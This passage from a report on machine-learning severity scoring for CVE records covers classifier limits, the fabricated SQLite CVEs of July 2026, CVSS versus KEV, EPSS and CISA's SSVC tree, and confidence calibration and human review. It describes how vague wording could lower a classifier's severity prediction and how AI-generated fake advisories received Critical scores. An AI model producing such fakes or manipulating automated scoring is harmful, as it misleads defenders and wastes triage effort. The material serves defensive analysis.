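No other team has published a repeat of the experiment, though the code and data are public. Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They kept duplicates out of the test set but did not split the reports by date, so some training reports may be newer than the test reports. GPT-4o-mini's pretraining data may also include descriptions of some of the older flaws.

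All 5,581 reports later became CVE records. In real use, the system would also receive reports that nobody confirms, and errors in the first step would affect the score. Ma and colleagues tested that step on a separate data set, so the 0.72 doesn't reflect ordinary bugs that the first step mistakes for vulnerabilities. It also leaves out reports that the system didn't score, such as the six of the 851 from which the sentence filter deleted everything.

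The early reports appeared 38 days before the NVD's score on average, with a range of 21 to 60 days. A team would gain all of that time only if it found and scored a report on the day it appeared. The range is narrow for a period that includes NIST's backlog, when many records waited months for a score, so the data set probably leaves out the slowest cases. NIST stopped routinely scoring most records in April 2026, so the lead over the first score from a CNA or CISA would be a more useful measure today.

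### Softer wording

A finished description can be misleading too. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn that a vendor or reporter could lower VLAI's predicted severity by leaving out a term such as "remote code execution" or describing the impact vaguely. They give no example of anyone doing this and did not test how well it would work. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that rewords real CVE descriptions and counts how many predictions change.

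Dixit and colleagues' word-count baseline gives an indirect reason to take the warning seriously. It only counts words and short phrases, which are chosen by whoever writes the description, yet it comes within a few points of their fine-tuned model on severity tiers.

The CVSS formula shows what is at stake. Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, with no login and no help from a victim. If all three impacts are High, the score is 9.8. If softer wording led a model to predict Low for all three, the calculation would be:

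- combined impact = 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.525
- impact = 6.42 × 0.525 = 3.37
- score = 3.37 + 3.89 = 7.26, rounded up to **7.3, High**

The flaw would lose its Critical label even though the software is just as vulnerable.

Omissions can raise the score as well as lower it. If a description leaves out the privileges an attacker needs, a model will often assume that none are needed. Mild wording can also have no effect. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 rated the RoboDK flaw High although the description mentioned only a possible crash. The model correctly rated NVIDIA's driver flaw, for which the description mentioned only "limited information disclosure", but it would have no way to tell if a vendor used the same phrase dishonestly.

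A vendor that is its own CNA has little need to trick a classifier into a low score, because it can publish one itself. The greater risk is in using a model as a second opinion. If the vendor writes a mild description and assigns a low score, a text-only model may well give a low score too. The match adds little evidence that the score is right, because both scores rest on the vendor's account of the flaw.

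Finders may have a motive to exaggerate a flaw's severity, since a severe flaw can bring more recognition or a larger reward. In extreme cases, the reported flaw may not exist.

### The fabricated SQLite records

SQLite is a database engine built into many applications and devices. Its developers are not a CNA, so other organisations can assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their code. One is MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the CVE programme and accepts reports through a public form.

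On 27 July 2026 MITRE published a group of records about SQLite, using identifiers it had reserved on 7 June. The records linked to a new GitHub repository whose owner had posted 55 advisories about SQLite, libraw (an image library) and an audio decoder. One record, CVE-2026-51302, described a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A remote attacker could supposedly use a malicious SQL statement to crash the service, leak data or run code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) reproduces the original record, in which the vendor, product and version fields all contained "n/a".

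The first known rebuttal came the next day. Nair (2026) opened a ticket for the Linux distribution Fedora, *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, about another of the records. Petr Khartskhaev, who was assigned the ticket, closed it in less than five hours and called the report "completely bogus".

On 29 July, SQLite's lead developer began receiving emails from security analysts about the CVE records for SQLite. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) told users that a random sample of the records had so far included no valid ones. When a user later asked whether MITRE had contacted the developers, he replied that it had not tried to.

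The most detailed check is Berger's *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops* (2026), published on 30 July for the security company JFrog. He compared six CVE records with SQLite's source code and ran each advisory's sample attack in an isolated copy of the program, using a tool that detects memory errors.

| Record | Score | What the source code shows | Result of the sample attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The developers added the named function in 2025, long after version 3.41.0 | Ran normally |
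| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The file with the supposed fix is identical before and after it | Invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines are a comment and an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The named function is not in version 3.41.0 | Error for malformed data |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines are 3555 and 3575, but the file has 2,706 lines | Error for malformed data |
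| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The program clears the pointer right after releasing the memory | Returned sorted results |

JFrog's broader audit of the 55 advisories found that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug with unverified details. GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, flagged the advisories as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and the missing functions are much stronger evidence that the flaws were invented. It is not known who posted the advisories or why.

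MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July, less than four days after publishing them. In *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, a post to the oss-security list, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that MITRE seemed to have rejected "the whole lot". He explained that most CNAs that assign identifiers for other people's code trust the person who requests one, because they often lack the money, software or access to check the claim.

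Hipp could have more control if SQLite became a CNA itself. When a user suggested this, he looked at the procedure and decided it was too much work.

### Who set the scores?

The public records suggest that CISA was the source of the Critical ratings, although Berger writes that the NVD assigned them and CISA agreed. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) has the note "NVD assessment not yet provided" in its CVSS version 4.0 section. NVD's *CVE-2026-51304 Detail* (2026) has the same note and lists CISA as the source of the weakness type, CWE-416 (use after free). The NVD's pages also display other organisations' scores, which readers can easily mistake for NIST's own.

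CISA is the most likely source of both 9.8 scores. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the 9.8 arrived in the same update as CWE-416 and a set of SSVC answers, the kind of data CISA adds through Vulnrichment. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51303* (2026) has the same pattern. The SSVC answers included "poc", meaning a public proof of concept exists. The advisories contained sample attacks, but none of the six that Berger ran worked.

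Red Hat, a Linux vendor, scored CVE-2026-51302 at 10.0. Its vector differed from the 9.8 one only in Scope, which Red Hat set to Changed. A day later, Berger noticed that the score had fallen to 7.6. Red Hat's internal ticket, *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), came from an import account, so software probably copied in the description, but that doesn't show how anyone arrived at the 10.0.

None of these sources shows whether a person or a program chose the values at CISA or Red Hat. There is no evidence that VLAI or any other text classifier was involved.

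### Why a fake can look severe to a model

A classifier could still have given much the same answer. The description of CVE-2026-51302 contains typical signs of a severe flaw:

| Wording | Value it suggests |
|---|---|
| "remote attacker" | Attack Vector: Network |
| No mention of a login | Privileges Required: None |
| No mention of a victim's help | User Interaction: None |
| "leak sensitive information" | Confidentiality: High |
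| "execute arbitrary code" | Integrity: High |
| "cause denial of service" | Availability: High |

With low attack complexity and unchanged scope, these values give a score of 9.8. That could be a reasonable score for a real flaw with the same description. CVSS measures a flaw's severity on the assumption that the flaw exists.

The models have no label for a flaw that doesn't exist. Dixit and colleagues left rejected records out of their data, which is sensible for a severity test but means the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 never learned from known fakes. Adding those records might help it recognize clumsy fakes, but not a false report that uses the same words as a true one.

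An early-warning system is even more exposed to false reports because it works before anyone has confirmed the flaw. The first step in the system by Ma and colleagues checks whether a report describes a plausible vulnerability, which a well-written fake also does. They tested how well GPT-4o-mini separates vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, but not how well it detects fake reports.

Fabricated records can also enter the training data. VLAI is retrained daily on new CVE records and CISA's scores, so the fakes could have served as labelled examples for a few days. A few dozen fakes among more than half a million records would hardly change the model, but a much larger campaign might.

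### Wrong labels after the rejection

When MITRE rejected the records, it replaced each description with a notice not to use the record. Copies elsewhere did not all follow at once:

- In CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), the data from the Linux vendor SUSE still had the severity "important" on 1 August. Red Hat's had changed to "None" by 4 August.
- OpenCVE replaced the description of CVE-2026-51302 but kept the heading "10.0 Critical".
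- OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from a database of open-source flaws, still had the false description and a score of 7.5 in a version modified about 13 hours after the rejection.

A model that labels OSV's copy would keep treating the flaw as real. Classifying the corrected text is also unsafe, because an encoder outputs a severity tier even for a withdrawal notice. A program should check a record's status before sending its description to a model.

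### What it takes to expose a fake

Some warning signs are visible without the source code. The SQLite records had no link to a code change, and SQLite's own list of vulnerabilities did not include them. But a real flaw may also be missing from the vendor's list on its first day. The "n/a" fields are weak evidence too, since MITRE often fails to fill them in, according to a user on the SQLite forum. They can also disappear, as by 29 July the NVD had added product data to CVE-2026-51304, which made the fake record look more complete.

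The decisive checks needed the code. The line numbers cited for CVE-2026-51296 don't exist in version 3.41.0, but a real report could name the wrong version. Khartskhaev found that the lines matched SQLite's latest branch, so he read the code there too. That code returned immediately after each point where it released memory and had no use-after-free. He also tried the sample attack, which failed. That failure alone would have been weaker evidence, because someone can write a bad test for a real bug.

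Only the developers can say whether they know of the flaw or have fixed it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51304*, the company relied on its analysts' own examination of the affected SQLite versions and on the developers' statement that the record was fictitious.

The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* reports Berger's argument that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to generate, while checking one takes as much effort as ever. One of the 55 advisories contained a real bug, which triagers would have missed if they had saved effort by dismissing everything from a suspicious source.

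A language model may be able to do part of the checking. SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the records through Claude, which labelled them as fabricated. Hipp doesn't say how many records were checked or whether Claude had the source code, and the result doesn't show how often such a check would reject a real flaw. SQLite is also a favourable case, because its code is public and may be in a large model's pretraining data. For closed software, the vendor would have to do the check, because an outside model would have no access to the code and wouldn't have been trained on it.

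## Does a correct severity label say what to patch first?

A correct severity label is not enough to decide what to patch first. A CVSS base score describes how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage a successful attack could do. It doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether an attacker could reach an organisation's own copy of the software.

| Question | Source of the answer | Can a text-only model answer it? |
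|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad would a successful attack be? | CVSS vector | Roughly |
| Likelihood: will someone attack this flaw soon? | Records of real attacks, and forecasts based on them | Only from indirect clues |
| Exposure: can an attacker reach the affected system? | The organisation's own inventory and network scans | No |

Many teams still sort their patches by CVSS score alone, which Cisco Talos considers the wrong way to set priorities.

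### How many severe flaws do attackers use?

A common rule is to fix every flaw with a severity score of 7.0 or higher, that is, every flaw rated High or Critical. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (March 2025) compares this rule with the attacks recorded over the following 30 days. The rule selected 50.7% of about 239,000 scored records. These included 74.6% of the flaws that attackers used in that period, but attackers used only about 6% of the selected flaws.

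The rule selected about 121,000 flaws, and attacks were observed that month on about 7,300 of them, or 6%. If those were 74.6% of all the attacked flaws, about 2,500 of the remaining 118,000 were also attacked, or 2%. A High or Critical flaw was therefore about three times as likely to be attacked as a Low or Medium one. Severity does carry some information about the likelihood of attack, but about 94% of the flaws the rule selected had no observed attacks that month.

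The work has grown with the number of records. In Epoch AI's data, High and Critical flaws made up 53% of the scored records from January to November 2026. At that share, a rule that selects all of these flaws would have picked out about 9,000 new records in November, though no single organisation runs all the affected software.

### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA started in November 2021, is a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Beardsley, in *KEVology*, explains how it works from experience, as he used to run it. A flaw must meet four conditions:

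- it has a CVE identifier
- a reasonable mitigation exists, usually a patch
- CISA has evidence of real exploitation, either its own or from trusted sources
- the flaw is relevant to US federal civilian interests

A flaw that is under attack can still fail one of these. CVE-2022-21894, known as BlackLotus, was missing in January 2026 because Windows users had no simple fix.

The catalogue is short. Aviatrix, a network security vendor, counted 1,612 entries on 5 June 2026, or 0.8% of the CVE records published since 2021. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than the 224 in 2025. The number of new CVE records more than doubled over the same period.

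Aviatrix rates 34% of the entries Critical, 54% High and 11% Medium. Beardsley's count from January 2026 has 16% Medium, probably because he took some scores from other sources. A team that fixes only High and Critical flaws would therefore skip about 11% to 16% of these known targets.

Some of the skipped flaws are very urgent. By mid-January 2026, CISA had given a deadline of less than a week to only 16 entries, and six of those were rated Medium. Two of the six, from Cisco and Microsoft, had a deadline of one day. CISA added each of the six to the catalogue on the same day as a more severe flaw from the same vendor, which suggests that attackers combined them. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so a flaw that does limited harm by itself gets a modest score even if it helps attackers exploit a worse one.

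Patching only the flaws in the KEV catalogue takes little work but leaves many exploited flaws open. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* cites 2022 data in which KEV flaws made up about 1% of open flaws on company networks. Empirical has recorded exploitation of more than 17,000 CVEs, so the catalogue's 1,477 entries at the time could cover at most 8.7% of them. Empirical sells a product that covers exploited flaws missing from the catalogue, and part of the difference comes from CISA's stricter conditions for listing a flaw. But even if Empirical's count were double the true number, the catalogue would still miss most exploited flaws.

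Organisations don't keep up even with this short list. They fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to a Verizon report quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

### EPSS: a forecast for every flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores for free, and Empirical Security trains the model. Each CVE gets a probability from 0 to 1 and a percentile, which is its rank among all CVEs.

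EPSS is a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. The first version had 16 input variables and the third about 1,500. Inputs to version 4 include:

- published exploit code
- mentions of the flaw on websites and news feeds
- reports on HackerOne
- CVSS scores, product names and broad weakness categories

The last group comes from the NVD, with CNAs and publishers such as CISA as a backup. A wrong severity label can therefore affect the EPSS score, but it is only one input among many. EPSS has not scored rejected records since version 4, so MITRE's withdrawal of the SQLite fakes should have removed them from EPSS.

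The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

The three rules create very different amounts of work:

| Rule | Share of flaws to fix | Share of fixes that address an attacked flaw | Share of attacked flaws covered |
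|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 50.7% | about 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4, set for similar coverage | 6% | 47% | about 75% |
| KEV catalogue | about 1% | Not reported | at most 8.7% |

The KEV row comes from different data, so it is only a rough comparison. The first two rows are from the same test. An earlier paper on EPSS version 3, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), also puts the effort at one-eighth that of a comparable CVSS strategy.

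A flaw with a low EPSS score can still be dangerous. In January 2026, about a quarter of KEV entries had an EPSS probability below 10%. The ten entries with the lowest probabilities were all flaws in Apple products. Beardsley points out that attacks on iPhones usually target a few selected people, such as journalists and activists, so most users face little danger from these flaws. A newsroom might still reasonably patch them first.

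EPSS scores can also be low for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Network Incidents' *Exploited network-gear CVEs from CISA's KEV* includes CVE-2026-76466, a fixed password built into Cisco's Expressway software. CISA listed it on 20 November 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Its EPSS probability was only 2.2%, though that still put it in the 83rd percentile.

KEV and EPSS work better together. O'Reilly reports that a security guide Anthropic published in April 2026 recommends patching the flaws listed in KEV first and using EPSS to rank the rest.

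### Can general language models forecast attacks?

Roytman's 2025 comparison, Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*, gave three general language models the CVE data for 50,000 flaws. The models estimated the probability that attackers would use each flaw in the next 30 days. The table shows how many of the exploited flaws a team would cover if it could fix only 10% of all flaws:

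| Model used for the ranking | Exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | about 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 35% |
| EPSS | about 80% |
| Empirical's commercial model | about 95% |

Choosing flaws at random would cover 10%. The language models often gave the same few probabilities, which left large groups of flaws tied. Their precision also dropped sharply once they had covered about 15% of the exploited flaws. According to Empirical, this happened because the models had run out of flaws with publicly known attacks.

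The scores cost $2,400. Empirical calculates that rescoring 250,000 flaws every hour would cost $288,000 a day. The daily figure depends heavily on the schedule and on running all three models. Rescoring them once a day would cost $12,000, and scoring November's 17,223 new records once would cost about $830.

Empirical trains EPSS and sells the model that ranked first in the test, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The test also varied the inputs along with the models, because EPSS learns from attack data while the language models worked from the CVE data in their prompts. A language model with access to the same attack data might do much better. All three models are also more than a year old.

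A later study, *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with twelve prompting techniques. The models answered questions from the decision method SSVC, including one about exploitation. They had to classify what is known about a flaw rather than forecast attacks. Nobody seems to have repeated the forecasting test with models from late 2026.

### SSVC: questions instead of a score

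In SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a team answers a few questions about a flaw, and a decision tree uses the combination of answers to determine what to do. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) made such a tree binding on US federal civilian agencies with directive BOD 26-04. Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so its deadlines apply from 7 December 2026.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the four questions:

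- **Listed:** is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Exposed:** can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- **Automatable:** can attackers reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them?
- **Total impact:** does the attacker gain full control of the software or see all information on the system?

The tree has 16 possible paths, which reduce to a few rules:

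| Questions answered "yes" | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are "automatable" and "total impact" |
| Only "listed" | 14 days |
| Only "exposed" or only "automatable" | 60 days |
| Only "total impact", or none | Next major system upgrade |

If a listed flaw has total impact and is either exposed or automatable, the agency must also check the system for signs of a break-in.

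CISA publishes three of the four answers for every CVE, as Tenable explains, but each agency has to determine for itself whether a system is exposed. An agency that can't tell must treat the system as exposed, according to Automox, a patching software vendor.

The tree should defer far more work than it speeds up. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

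### Two flaws, five rules

Suppose a model predicts a score of 9.8 for a new flaw in software that runs only on an isolated test system. A second flaw scores 6.5 and affects an internet-facing server. It is in the KEV catalogue because attackers are already using it. They can exploit it without a login or any action by a victim, but its impact on confidentiality and integrity is low. Attackers can automate exploitation of both flaws.

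| Rule | 9.8, isolated test system | 6.5, internet-facing server | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest CVSS score | 9.8 | 6.5 | Test system |
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | Fix | No action | Test system |
| KEV catalogue | Not listed | Listed | Server |
| EPSS | 1% | 40% | Server |
| CISA's tree | 60 days | 3 days | Server |

The SANS Internet Storm Center uses the same two scores to argue that a 9.8 vulnerability nobody is exploiting is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 vulnerability under attack. Only about half of the fine-tuned Phi-3.5's Critical labels are correct, but an error in the predicted 9.8 wouldn't change the patching order under the last three rules.

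Connecting the test system to the internet would cut its deadline under CISA's tree from 60 days to 3, but the CVSS and EPSS scores would stay the same.

### What severity offers on the first day

The server comes first in this example largely because CISA has listed the flaw. Before the listing, its deadline under the tree would have been 14 days, or 60 if attackers couldn't automate the attack.

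Among flaws published since 2022 that CISA has listed, the median time from publication to listing is nine days, and nearly half were listed within a week, according to Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026). Aviatrix reports yearly medians of 15 to 44 days for additions since 2023, but these include old flaws that attackers have returned to. Attackers can also exploit a flaw before CISA lists it, and the guidance for the new directive doesn't cover those cases, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

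A severity label can be available within seconds and is a reasonable first guess at what to patch. Of the KEV entries that Aviatrix counted, 89% were High or Critical. Aviatrix argues that the properties that attract attackers also raise the severity score. In 42% of the entries, an attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network without a login, any action by the victim or special conditions.

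The predicted vector is more useful than the severity tier for deciding what to patch first. Beardsley looks for flaws that can be exploited over the network without privileges or user interaction and that have a high impact on integrity. Such flaws can give an outside attacker immediate access, and about a third of KEV entries fit the description. A team could apply the same filter to predicted vectors on the first day, but a model that predicts "no privileges" too often would cause extra false alarms.

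Some organisations must patch by severity because a contract or policy sets their deadlines by severity tier. Federal agencies were among them until June 2026. The new directive may change such contracts over time. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that agencies must review their contracts and that cloud providers may see the new requirements in FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services.

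### How one wrong label moves a deadline

The old federal rule, BOD 19-02, gave agencies 15 days to fix a Critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days to fix a High one. For CVE-2024-0003, the Pure Storage flaw, agencies would have had 30 days under the NVD's score of 7.2 but only 15 days under the fine-tuned Phi-3.5's score of 9.8.

The opposite error, labeling a Critical flaw High, sets the patching deadline 15 days later and leaves the system open to attack for longer. In the earlier example of 1,000 new records, the model raised 106 false Critical alarms and missed 30 Critical flaws. If all these flaws affected internet-facing systems, 106 deadlines would be too early and about 30 too late.

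CISA's new tree doesn't use the severity tier, but a wrong answer about technical impact can still move a deadline. For flaws that are not in the KEV catalogue, the deadlines are:

| System and flaw | Partial impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days |
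| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days |

The impact label makes no difference on systems that outsiders can't reach, so a team that knows which systems are exposed can tolerate more labelling errors. On exposed systems, a wrong impact label delays patching by 11 or 46 days.

Federal agencies can take the impact value from CISA. A team that doesn't want to wait for it might infer total impact whenever a model predicts High for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 predicts High too often for all three, so a team using this shortcut would probably set too many three-day deadlines.

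## Which predictions should a person check?

The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 gets the severity tier wrong for about 301 of every 1,000 records. No signal identifies exactly those records for a person to check, but the model's confidence, a second model's answer and the record itself all give clues.

### What a confidence of 98% means

The 98% that VLAI gives a description containing "execute arbitrary code" is a softmax value, not a measured success rate. Training rewards high values for the correct tier on the training records. A model that has partly memorised those records can produce equally high values for new ones but be right less often.

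*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) defines a classifier as calibrated if its output works as a reliable probability. Of 100 predictions a calibrated classifier makes with 98% confidence, about 98 should be right. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report VLAI's accuracy but don't compare it with the model's confidence, so their paper doesn't show how often predictions made with 98% confidence are right. The CIRCL training log described earlier showed signs of overconfidence in an experimental version.

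Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A program that gave every 2024 record a 13% chance of being Critical would be almost perfectly calibrated, because 13% of them were, but it couldn't distinguish the Critical records from the rest.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

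| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 600 | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| 60–80% | 400 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.106. A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the chosen reference labels, so a model calibrated on the NVD's scores may be overconfident when judged against a vendor's scores.

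Temperature scaling is a simple repair. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which a team fits on held-back records. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With a temperature of 2, the four-tier example from the explanation of softmax changes as follows:

| Tier | Original probability | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Medium | 12.0% | 19.5% |
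| High | 32.6% | 32.1% |
| Critical | 53.8% | 41.2% |

Critical is still the most probable tier, so the prediction and the model's accuracy stay the same. VLAI would need a new fit for each daily version, because retraining changes the logits.

Asking a chatbot-style model how sure it is works less well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that four models expressed in words had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for calibrated confidence.

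### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

With threshold-based deferral, a program accepts predictions above a chosen confidence and sends the rest to an analyst. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how a stricter threshold lowers the error rate among accepted predictions but leaves more cases for people. The CVSS predictor in *AgenticVM* can flag descriptions with a low softmax value for manual review.

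A team can set the confidence threshold by comparing the time a check takes with the time an uncaught error wastes. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error wastes two hours on average. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 10/120, or about 8%, so the program should accept a prediction without a check only if its confidence is at least 92%. This works only if the confidence is calibrated and the check finds the right answer. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) also warns that better confidence scores may not lead to a better review policy, and measures the two separately.

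Nobody seems to have published a test of calibration or deferral for severity tiers or weakness types predicted from CVE descriptions. *When to Trust the Map* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test on CVE text, which matched descriptions of car-related flaws with attackers' tactics and techniques. GPT-5.2 proposed the matches, answering each question five times, and in a separate call scored how well the description supported each match. A small logistic regression combined the consistency of the answers with these scores into one confidence value, which the team then calibrated.

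The test covered 58 records from 2024 and 2025, with 185 proposed matches:

| Threshold for acceptance | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Sent to an analyst | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 125 | 54% | 53 | 7 |
| 0.38 | 83 | 72% | 95 | 7 |
| 0.74 | 49 | 88% | 129 | 7 |

At the strictest threshold, analysts would still have to review 70% of the matches, and about 88% of the accepted matches would be correct. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 78% to 96%. The model also never proposed 25 of the 98 correct matches, so no threshold could recover them.

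The confidence value ranked a correct match above a wrong one 87% of the time. Without the check against the description, this fell to 71%, so repeating a question is a much weaker test than looking for evidence in the text. Calibration lowered the calibration error from 0.071 to 0.057, which made the threshold easier to interpret, but it left the ranking unchanged and so did not help identify wrong matches.

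Two studies of a different task, detecting flaws in source code, also suggest that confidence helps identify which predictions to check. In *ObliVul* (2026), the error rate generally rose as the program accepted less confident predictions, and temperature scaling made only minor corrections to the confidence scores. In *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems with Cross-Domain and In-Domain Few-Shot Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), sending the least confident half of the cases to an expert would have caught most of the errors. The gain could still be modest, since a random half would have caught about 50% of them.

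### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, review its use on text and describe it as theoretically sound and practically useful. For severity tiers, a team that wants the reference tier to be in the set 90% of the time could proceed as follows:

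1. Take 1,000 labelled records that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each record, subtract the model's probability for the reference tier from 1. A high result means the model considered the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the results and take the 901st smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new record, include every tier whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.75, the set contains every tier with a probability of at least 25%. In the unscaled example above, the set would contain High and Critical. A report could go through automatically if its set has one tier and go to an analyst if it has several.

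The 90% guarantee requires new records to resemble the 1,000 used to set the cut-off, though it doesn't require calibrated probabilities. New products, new phrasing or a different labeller can break it. The guarantee is an average over all records. Low flaws made up only 1.9% of the 2024 records, so the sets could leave out the correct tier for every one of them and still reach 90% overall. Separate cut-offs for each tier would solve this, but 1,000 records would include only about 19 Low flaws to set that tier's cut-off.

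### When two models disagree

A second model provides a signal even if neither model reports its confidence. Dixit and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 with the word-count baseline, using formula scoring, on all 36,325 records from 2024:

| Correct severity tier | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Both | 61.3% |
| Only the fine-tuned model | 8.6% |
| Only the word-count baseline | 5.9% |
| Neither | 24.2% |

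The two systems disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on 14.5% of records. When both are wrong, they may or may not choose the same tier. They therefore agree on at most 85.5% of records. Both are right on 61.3% of records, so their accuracy when they agree is at least 61.3/85.5, or 71.7%.

That minimum is only 1.8 points above the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy. The more often the two systems make different mistakes on the same record, the higher the true figure is. If they gave different tiers in half of the "neither" cases, their accuracy when they agree would be 84%. Dixit and colleagues publish both systems' predictions for every record, so anyone can calculate the exact figure.

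Disagreement between the two systems is the more useful sign that a person should check a prediction. When they disagree, the fine-tuned model is right at most 59% of the time (8.6/14.5). For weakness types, exactly one system is right for 9.4% of records, and when the systems agree, they are right at least 71.1% of the time.

At least one of the two systems assigns the correct tier for 75.8% of records. Dixit and colleagues call this an upper bound and did not build a combined system. To reach that accuracy, a program would have to pick the correct answer every time only one system was right, without knowing the reference label. Always choosing the fine-tuned model gives 69.9%, and choosing between the two at random would give 68.5%.

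An "at least one right" figure means little, because two programs that ignore the text can score high on it. If one always answers "Medium" and the other always answers "High", at least one of them is right for 84.8% of the same records.

Agreement among more models does not prove that an answer is correct either. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained combined classifiers on six large models' answers and on measures of how strongly the models agreed, but these classifiers beat GPT-5 alone by only about one point.

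### How people treat a suggested label

A check helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the model. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and missing a problem that the aid didn't flag. In patching, a team might make an emergency fix for a flaw wrongly labeled Critical, or never open a report of a serious flaw because it is labeled Medium.

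The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A form that lets an analyst accept a vector with one click but requires eight choices to change it would create the same problem.

Experience seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 39% of the public's (95% interval 19% to 81%), after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies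 that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result, so they may overstate automation bias among security analysts.

A model's tone can mislead analysts, though. In a user study of cybersecurity tasks, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that some participants gave up a correct answer when a language model confidently gave a wrong one. Others ignored correct advice because it sounded hesitant.

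*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from daily work. It describes a 14-month field study in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts. Two researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports. Experienced colleagues could use it during the last four months, and in over 90% of cases they reused its output in their closing reports. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, compared with their own estimates for manual work.

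Such heavy reuse could reflect good output or too much trust, and the study had no controlled comparison to show which. Banstola and colleagues found that ease of verification had the biggest effect on adoption, because the assistant presented evidence in the format analysts already used. A CVSS tool could do the same by showing the sentence that supports each metric value, or "not stated" if there isn't one.

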